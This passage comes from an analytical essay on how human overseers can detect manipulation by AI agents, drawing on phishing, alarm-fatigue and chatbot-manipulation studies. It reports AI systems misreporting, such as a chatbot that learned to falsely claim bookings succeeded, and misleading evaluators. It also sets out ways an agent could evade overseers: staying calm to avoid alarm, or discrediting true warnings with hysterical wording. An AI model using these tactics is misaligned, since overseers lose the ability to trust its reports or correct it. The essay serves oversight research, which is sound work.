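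Alarm can therefore change the decision only if C/L lies between the probability after calm and the probability after alarm, which are 1.6 and 5.8 percent in the first example. The table applies this to three changes, assuming that a check costs $20 in reviewer time.

| Change | Loss a check would avert | Threshold (C/L) | If 2% of messages are manipulative | If 20% are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
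| Login code for a payment service | $100,000 | 0.02% | Always check | Always check |
| Tool for booking meeting rooms | $600 | 3.3% | Check if alarmed | Always check |
| Wording of a help page | $100 | 20% | Never check | Check if alarmed |

The reviewer should check the login code whether or not they feel alarmed. Someone who checked only when alarmed would miss 140 of the 200 manipulative messages. For the help page, the probability of manipulation is only 5.8 percent even when the reviewer is alarmed, well below the 20 percent needed to justify a check. Alarm changes the decision only for the meeting-room tool, and if the agent manipulated people more often, the reviewer should check that regardless of alarm too.

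Even for the meeting-room tool, using alarm to decide which messages to check saves little. Per 1,000 messages, checking everything costs $20,000, and checking nothing costs $12,000 because 20 manipulative messages get through. Checking only the 104 alarming messages costs $2,080, and the 14 manipulative messages that cause no alarm cost another $8,400. The total is $10,480, about 13 percent less than checking nothing.

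Checking is more worthwhile than these figures suggest, for two reasons. Honest agents also make mistakes, which a check may find. Strong emotion also worsens people's judgment, so a check may prevent a larger loss when the reviewer is alarmed. If alarm doubled that loss for the help page, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, which is still above 5.8 percent.

Some organisations deliberately set a very low threshold for reporting. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a field experiment on phishing at a government ministry that told staff to report any doubtful email. The ministry judged that a false report would do much less harm than a successful attack. The policy caused no reported trouble at the time, but elsewhere many false reports could overwhelm the people who read them.

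Medicine has a similar calculation that also covers the verdict version of the rule. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only when the probability falls between them.

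For an overseer, refusing the change is the equivalent of treatment. Suppose an honest change is worth $200, and a $20 check would settle whether the message is manipulative. If p is the probability of manipulation, refusing without a check loses $200 × (1 − p) on average, so it beats checking only if p is above 90 percent. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise p above 90 percent only if the overseer already put it above 75 percent. An overseer who was already that suspicious of an agent should probably not be using it.

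By the same arithmetic, the verdict version can be good advice about phone calls. An honest call from a stranger is often not worth the trouble of checking, so hanging up is reasonable even if the caller is probably honest.

### Emergencies and alarm fatigue

The first example assumed that honest messages alarm the reviewer 10 percent of the time, but honest reports of emergencies must be alarming far more often. Suppose that 80 percent of manipulative reports of a server attack are alarming, and 70 percent of honest ones are. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and alarm raises a 2 percent probability of manipulation only to 2.3 percent. If real attacks are rare, the claim that one is happening may itself be good evidence of manipulation, but the reviewer can take that into account without feeling alarmed, and the alarm adds almost no further evidence.

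People disagree about whether urgency makes a message suspicious. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by language models, participants explained what made the messages seem trustworthy or suspicious. Of the comments that took a side on urgency or pressure, 52.4 percent counted it in the message's favour and 47.6 percent against. One person listed a sense of urgency and a professional appearance among an email's strengths, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" Urgency evidently reassures some readers, though these counts of comments don't show how many people would have fallen for the emails.

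Frequent false alarms also affect how people respond to later ones. The best-studied case is intensive care, where monitors sound an alarm when a patient's readings leave a set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86 to 99.5 percent of these alarms are false, a range that includes the reviewer's 94 percent. It also reports that nurses have to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Nurses come to ignore alarms or turn them off, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites US Food and Drug Administration figures that attribute 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms.

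*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to alarms about as often as they think the alarms are right. If they think an alarm is 10 percent reliable, they respond about 10 percent of the time. Responding this way ignores the stakes. A reviewer who had learned that their alarm was right 6 percent of the time, and acted on 6 percent of their alarms, would check only three or four of the 200 manipulative messages, when for the login code they should have checked them all.

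Overseers may suffer less from this than nurses, because they get fewer alarms. At the rates in the first example, a reviewer who reads 50 messages a day would feel alarmed about five times. But a hospital monitor stays just as loud however often it is wrong, while a reviewer's alarm at a familiar kind of message may fade until they no longer feel it.

### Rare manipulation

When manipulation is rare, each alarm is weaker evidence of it. People also get worse at finding what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

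Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say one was present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller.

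If an overseer's alarm changed in the same way, it would become stronger evidence but occur less often. If the reviewer is as good as before at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, but now feels alarmed at only 2 percent of honest messages instead of 10, the usual statistical model predicts alarm at about 10 percent of manipulative messages instead of 30. The likelihood ratio rises from 3 to almost 5, but about 90 percent of manipulative messages now cause no alarm, up from 70 percent.

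*No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* found that people missed rare threatening targets as often as rare neutral ones. However, finding a threatening object in a picture is very different from reading a threatening message.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An overseer who checks every alarming message and keeps finding honest ones gets this kind of feedback. An overseer who gets no feedback may have the opposite problem. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, they widened a category as its members became rarer. An overseer who rarely saw manipulation, and never learned whether their judgments were correct, might gradually start to count ordinary enthusiasm as manipulation.

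The most direct evidence about overseers comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

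The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the company's real users approve 97 percent of such requests, which suggests that few read them closely. But they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The dangerous command came without any plea or deadline, so the study can't show whether testers would have noticed emotional pressure. It does suggest that by the fiftieth request, many people no longer read closely enough to react emotionally to the words.

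### Manipulators that know the rule

So far, the hit rate has been fixed, but a manipulator that knows overseers distrust alarm can lower it. If its messages alarm the reviewer as often as honest ones do, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. If 5 percent of its messages alarm the reviewer, compared with 10 percent of honest ones, the ratio is 0.5. Alarm then lowers the probability of manipulation from 2 to 1 percent, so a reviewer who still treats it as a warning will be more suspicious of the messages that are less likely to be manipulative.

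A manipulator could also use the rule to discredit a true report. Suppose a company requires its agent to report any security check it removes from the code. An agent that wanted the removal to go through could report it truthfully but in hysterical language, so that the reviewer would dismiss the report as another attempt at manipulation. In experiments by Phillips and colleagues, emotional wording lowered people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so the trick might partly work even on people who had never heard of the rule.

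This trick works best against a reviewer who treats alarm as proof of manipulation, because that reviewer rejects the warning without checking it. A reviewer who treats alarm as a reason to check would find that the warning was true. The agent could get around that by first sending dozens of lurid but true warnings about trivial matters, until the reviewer stopped checking.

Training could lead an agent to exploit the rule even if the agent doesn't understand it. If developers penalise a model whenever overseers report feeling manipulated, it might learn to avoid the penalty either by no longer manipulating them or by manipulating them without causing the feeling.

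Something similar happened in another experiment by Williams and colleagues. A chatbot tried to book tickets for simulated users, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. The users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

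Such filtering often reduced harmful behaviour in the other settings, so the experiments don't show that penalising visible manipulation always backfires. They also used simulated users and a small model. But the filter was a language model that read the conversations for harm, whereas an overseer relying on alarm would miss calmly worded manipulation, leaving more of it for the model to learn.

The best-known evidence with real people is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. Training barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

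However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training had cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the text at all. When they fixed these faults for one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer earned higher rewards by getting worse at the task. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, which had similar but milder problems.

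The critics, including Carroll, who also worked on the booking experiment, accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But they dispute how much ordinary training leads models to act on it. Their findings suggest that the danger is greatest when a model can't do what is asked but can still win approval, such as when an agent can't repair the login code.

### What staying calm costs a manipulator

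A defender of the rule could reply that it may help even if manipulators adapt to it. If alarming people is an effective way to influence them, a manipulator that has to avoid alarming them loses an effective method. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, hidden persuasion worked less often than open persuasion.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether models push a goal less when they have to hide it. They had 15 models play a company's chat assistant and gave each the goal of getting customers to choose an option it would not otherwise recommend. Among the nine open-source models, 54.1 percent of replies pushed that option, compared with 13.9 percent without the goal. When the instructions also said to hide the goal, the figure fell to 26.2 percent, and with a calm style that stuck to "plain facts" it fell to 21.4 percent.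 Secrecy therefore removed about 70 percent of the pushing above the baseline, and the calm style about 80 percent.

This supports the defender's reply, but the researchers counted the assistants' replies rather than customers' decisions. Other language models judged which replies were pushing and may have missed the subtlest ones. The assistants may also have taken the instruction to sound neutral as an instruction to be neutral, which a model with its own goal might not do.

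Secrecy also helped the operator avoid blame. Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell whether an assistant's push came from an operator's goal, using examples in which the assistant was open about that goal. When the assistant hid the goal, the software scored 53 percent, while guessing would score 50. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84 percent, so a detector that has seen calm manipulation can do much better.

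The rule could reduce successful manipulation by making manipulators stay calm, but a rough calculation shows that this gain is limited. Suppose an alarming plea would succeed 60 percent of the time and a calm one 40 percent, a gap like the one in the book experiment, and that alarmed reviewers always check and always find the problem. If 30 percent of alarming pleas alarm the reviewer, such pleas succeed 42 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.7), still slightly more often than calm ones. If more than a third do, the manipulator does better to stay calm, and succeeds 40 percent of the time however sensitive reviewers become.

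On these figures, the rule cuts the manipulator's success rate by about a third but can't cut it further. That might be worthwhile against an agent with only one chance to get a harmful change approved. But a coding agent may send requests every day, and if each of three calm attempts has a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent.

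## What should an overseer do after noticing a strong reaction?

A reviewer who is alarmed by the agent's warning about the login code and decides to check it still has to choose how. Advice on fraud and on AI includes several steps, such as applying criteria set before the message arrived, waiting, restating the claim in neutral words, verifying it outside the conversation, and asking someone who hasn't read the exchange. Researchers have tested methods similar to some of these steps, but the support for others is mainly advice.

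### From the feeling to a decision

Before any message arrives, while everyone is calm, a team could agree that nobody approves a change that weakens a login check unless the server's own records show the problem it is supposed to fix. An alarmed reviewer then only has to find out whether those records exist, instead of judging how much fear is reasonable.

The experiments closest to testing fixed criteria studied measures that make people think before they accept an AI system's recommendation, such as having them commit to their own judgment first. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. In single decisions, such measures reduced over-reliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. These results therefore give fixed criteria only mixed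 support, and that support is indirect because committing to a judgment differs from committing to a standard of evidence.

The most common advice is to wait, which Kircanski and colleagues recommended without testing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which security warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. The warnings were also designed to attract attention, so the delay may explain only part of the improvement. Waiting also does little good unless the reviewer uses the time to look something up.

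The reviewer could begin by rewriting the agent's plea in neutral words: "The agent says an attack on the login system is about to succeed. It asks for approval now. It has attached no records." This makes the missing records much easier to see. Walsh suggests asking the AI system itself for neutral, academic answers, but the consultant study did not test this, and an agent that rewrites its own message also chooses what to leave out. The assistants tested by Jiang and colleagues sometimes pushed a hidden goal even when told to stick to plain facts, so it is safer for the reviewer to do the rewriting. Even then, rewriting may not help the reviewer judge the claim, since reinterpreting what had provoked their emotions didn't help people in the studies by Bago and colleagues.

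Checking the server's records outside the conversation is most likely to settle the matter, because those records don't depend on how the agent describes them. Checking works best when it is easy. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which an AI system's explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. So a reviewer with a link to the login records is more likely to look at them than one who has to ask another department.

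Being able to check a claim easily doesn't always protect people from manipulation. In one experiment, a chatbot praised the more expensive and lower-rated of two real hotels in Paris. Participants could compare the hotels through links to Google, but half of those who received no help with spotting manipulation still chose the one the chatbot praised.

Finally, the reviewer can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Walsh similarly recommends that companies run separate "judge agents" to criticise another AI system's output, though the consultant study did not test this advice either. A colleague who reads the whole exchange will see the same deadline and the same talk of ruined customers, so the reviewer should give them only the code, the neutral version of the claim and any records, without adding an opinion. The same applies to a judge agent, which could otherwise adopt the first agent's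 framing.

### Putting a name to the feeling

All of these steps are easier if the reviewer knows which part of the message caused the reaction. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested software that tries to identify that part. They had 488 people in the United States each send seven to ten messages to a chatbot, asking for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer each person towards a harmful belief, such as one that favoured high-risk financial decisions.

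About half the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting the participant, and the hidden aim it might serve.

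People who chatted without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. Those who had the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. They also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 compared with 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and reliability. Both groups finished about 11 points more confident in their beliefs than when they started.

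The researchers had first tried an early version on 12 people. One of them had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but didn't know how, and said that the tags made it more apparent. The rule is meant for this situation. A label ties a feeling about the whole message to certain words and suggests what those words are doing. In the login case, the reviewer may not know whether the deadline, the customers' savings or the compliment is affecting them. If a label marks the compliment as flattery, they can cross it out and look at what remains, including the claim about attackers. The label doesn't show whether that claim is true.

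Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so the study can't show how often the labels would make people reject good advice. But the labels may have made people more distrustful of AI assistants in general. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people who had seen the labels than among those who hadn't.

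Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it is also unclear which part of the software helped. Much of the benefit may have come from the plain warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. An overseer who already knows that agents can manipulate people might gain less.

The researchers also classified the 1,927 messages that people with the labels sent. About 40 percent showed no resistance, and only 1.1 percent asked for sources or proof. People who more often expressed a feeling, usually disbelief, tended to move less towards the harmful belief (a correlation of −0.22). This is weak evidence for taking such reactions seriously, because people who were already hard to persuade may have expressed disbelief more often.

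Participants accused the chatbot of manipulation or bias in only 4.6 percent of messages, and these accusations had no reliable relationship with which way their beliefs moved. A reviewer who suspects the agent therefore has little reason to confront it. Smith and colleagues suggest that in serious cases the safest course may be to leave the conversation, use a different agent or consult a source that isn't AI. They couldn't test this, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

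### A dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried a simpler kind of warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used five kinds of manipulation at ten set points in the conversations. For two groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked and showed a short question about the reply whenever separate software detected manipulation in it. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing. Two more groups instead learned about the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and a control group had no help.

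Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. People who received warnings they could dismiss followed the chatbot's steering at 53.7 percent of the points where it tried to steer them, compared with 71.7 percent in the control group. However, the warnings didn't significantly increase flagging or participants' later ratings of how much manipulation there had been.

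So people can resist manipulation without reporting that they noticed it. Flagging also took an extra click in the middle of a task, and some people may have seen no point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at. The low figures therefore don't prove that participants felt nothing. But the result makes it harder to defend a rule that applies only once overseers notice manipulation themselves.

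Requiring a written answer had no detectable benefit. People who had to write one followed the chatbot 63.0 percent of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the control group or from the group that could dismiss the warnings. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The software also accepted any text, so a participant in a hurry could type a word or two. Reviewers who choose to write down an objection may gain more from it, but this experiment doesn't support requiring them to write something after every warning.

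The results varied widely with the type of manipulation. The table covers all five groups together.

| Type | What the chatbot did | Flagged | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Complimented the person's taste, then made a suggestion | 4.0% | 77.0% |
| Claims of human experience | Described memories or sensations as its own | 14.0% | 73.3% |
| Sneaking | Slipped in a topic the person hadn't raised | 2.0% | 68.0% |
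| Harmful advice | Encouraged overeating or sharing clients' names | 2.0% | 60.0% |
| Brand bias | Described one option warmly and the other in a flat sentence | about 7% | 29.3% |

The flagging figure for brand bias is an estimate based on the overall average. The figure for following harmful advice is probably too low, because this advice came at the end of each task and the researchers counted the 18 percent of decisions that went unanswered as refusals. About 73 percent of people who answered followed the advice.

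Flattery again looks hard to detect by feeling, since people seldom flagged it and usually accepted the suggestion that came with it. Claims of human experience were the easiest to notice, but noticing them didn't seem to help much. The figure for brand bias may be low partly because participants had to choose between two named options, while in the other cases they could just agree to a suggestion. Some of those suggestions may also have been good, in which case accepting them was not a mistake.

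The experiment included ordinary turns with no planned manipulation, but the results on following advice cover only the manipulative turns, so they don't show whether the barking dog also made people less willing to follow the chatbot's honest suggestions.

### When the monitor is wrong

Software that watches for manipulation also makes mistakes. Each participant saw 28 replies, and the researchers had planned ten of them to be manipulative. In the group with dismissable warnings, the software missed an average of 1.3 of the ten and flagged 4.1 of the other 18. Its hit rate was about 87 percent and its false alarm rate about 23 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9.

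A third of the flagged replies were therefore honest, even though more than a third of all the replies were manipulative. If only 2 percent of an agent's messages were manipulative, the same software would flag about 175 of the 200 manipulative messages in every 10,000, along with about 2,200 honest ones. About 7 percent of the flagged messages would be manipulative.

These figures are approximate because the chatbot didn't always follow the plan. Two researchers checked a sample of replies, and each found manipulation in 88 percent of those planned as manipulative and in 2 percent of the others. The software agreed with the plan 92 percent of the time in the laboratory, when the researchers selected it from nine candidates, but only about 80 percent of the time with real participants.

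Subtler manipulation is harder to detect. The labels in the experiment by Smith and colleagues were unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A company overseeing an agent with a hidden aim can't count on seeing such a plan. When two of the researchers labeled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, between 0.01 and 0.11.

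The same words, such as a lurid description of an attack, would often trigger both a monitor's warning and an overseer's own alarm. In that case, the second warning adds little to the first. If the two were independent, and the overseer's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 3, both together would have a ratio of nearly 12 and would raise a 2 percent probability of manipulation to about 19 percent.

Mistaken warnings can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a fact-checking monitor's errors drew people away from accurate information. They add that a monitor could itself be used to steer people if it changes their decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, and they want independent auditors to examine such software. An overseer should treat a monitor's warning like their own alarm, as a reason to look at the records. Both groups of researchers caution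 that people get used to repeated warnings, and neither experiment lasted more than one session.

### Training people in advance

Most organisations rely on training instead of live warnings. A study at the University of California, Los Angeles shows that such training can seem to work without improving people's judgment. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, asked 214 younger and older adults to sort 24 emails, half of them scams, before and after a short lesson. Some only read about common signs of a scam, such as urgency, misspellings and wrong addresses. Others also practised by clicking on the signs in three scam emails, and a control group had no lesson.

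After the practice, people caught 81 percent of scams, up from 70 percent, but recognised only 46 percent of honest emails, down from 59 percent. Out of 100 scams and 100 honest emails, they would have judged 129 correctly before the practice and 127 after it. Their discernment didn't change significantly, although they became more confident in their answers. A course that only made people more suspicious would produce almost exactly this result.

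Alberts and colleagues think the extra caution may still protect people from fraud. They may be right about personal email, where ignoring an honest survey does little harm. But an overseer who turned down more than half of an agent's honest requests would not be doing the job. Extra confidence could make this worse, because the overseer might decide that a request they distrust needs no checking.

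Training also has a small effect on what people do at work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation for eight months. The organisation sent them simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked the link saw either a training page or, in a randomly chosen control group, an ordinary error message. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. The failure rate did not clearly depend on how recently someone had completed the annual security course.

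The content of the email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients, while others fooled more than 30 percent. Without a control group, an organisation could easily mistake a run of unconvincing emails for successful training.

Part of the problem was that few people received the training. Typically only a tenth of employees clicked on a given phishing email and so saw the training page, and more than half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later phishing link. That could be because the training works when people pay attention, or because careful people are more likely to finish it. Employees who completed more training on static pages tended to do worse.

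Ho and colleagues also describe research by Lain and others in which employees who received training did no better than those who received only emails warning of the consequences of failing again. If that result holds, much of the benefit comes from the reminder. Similarly, the emotional-language video helped people judge headlines only when it came with an accuracy prompt.

A reminder at the moment of decision may therefore help an overseer more than an annual course. The barking dog experiment also suggests this, since the dog interrupted people before they chose, whereas the phishing lesson appeared only after they had clicked. But the evidence isn't conclusive. In the dog experiment, people who learned about manipulation beforehand followed the chatbot about 60 percent of the time, not significantly worse than those who got dismissable warnings.

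### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon give some overseers a legal role. It covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and education but probably not an agent that edits login code. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that an organisation using a high-risk system must receive it in a form that lets its overseers understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, the remaining requirements are that overseers can disregard or reverse the output, intervene, and stop the system.

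These rules don't apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't tell overseers to monitor their emotions, and automation bias differs from manipulation because a person can rely too much on a system that doesn't try to influence them. Still, the steps for checking an alarming message would help with both problems, particularly verification outside the conversation. The power to override and stop the system also matters, because an overseer who recognizes a manipulative message needs the authority to refuse the request.

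The clause on awareness looks weaker. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the companies that supply the systems, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiment with the barking dog gives some support to this concern, because the warnings changed people's decisions but not their reported awareness. A provider could explain automation bias in a manual and have little effect on what overseers approve.

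The law requires oversight to be effective, but it is also uncertain how anyone will judge whether it is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how regulators could test this. Official technical standards should eventually help, but European Parliament Research reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. One possible test is to slip manipulative and honest requests into an overseer's normal work and count how many of each they approve.
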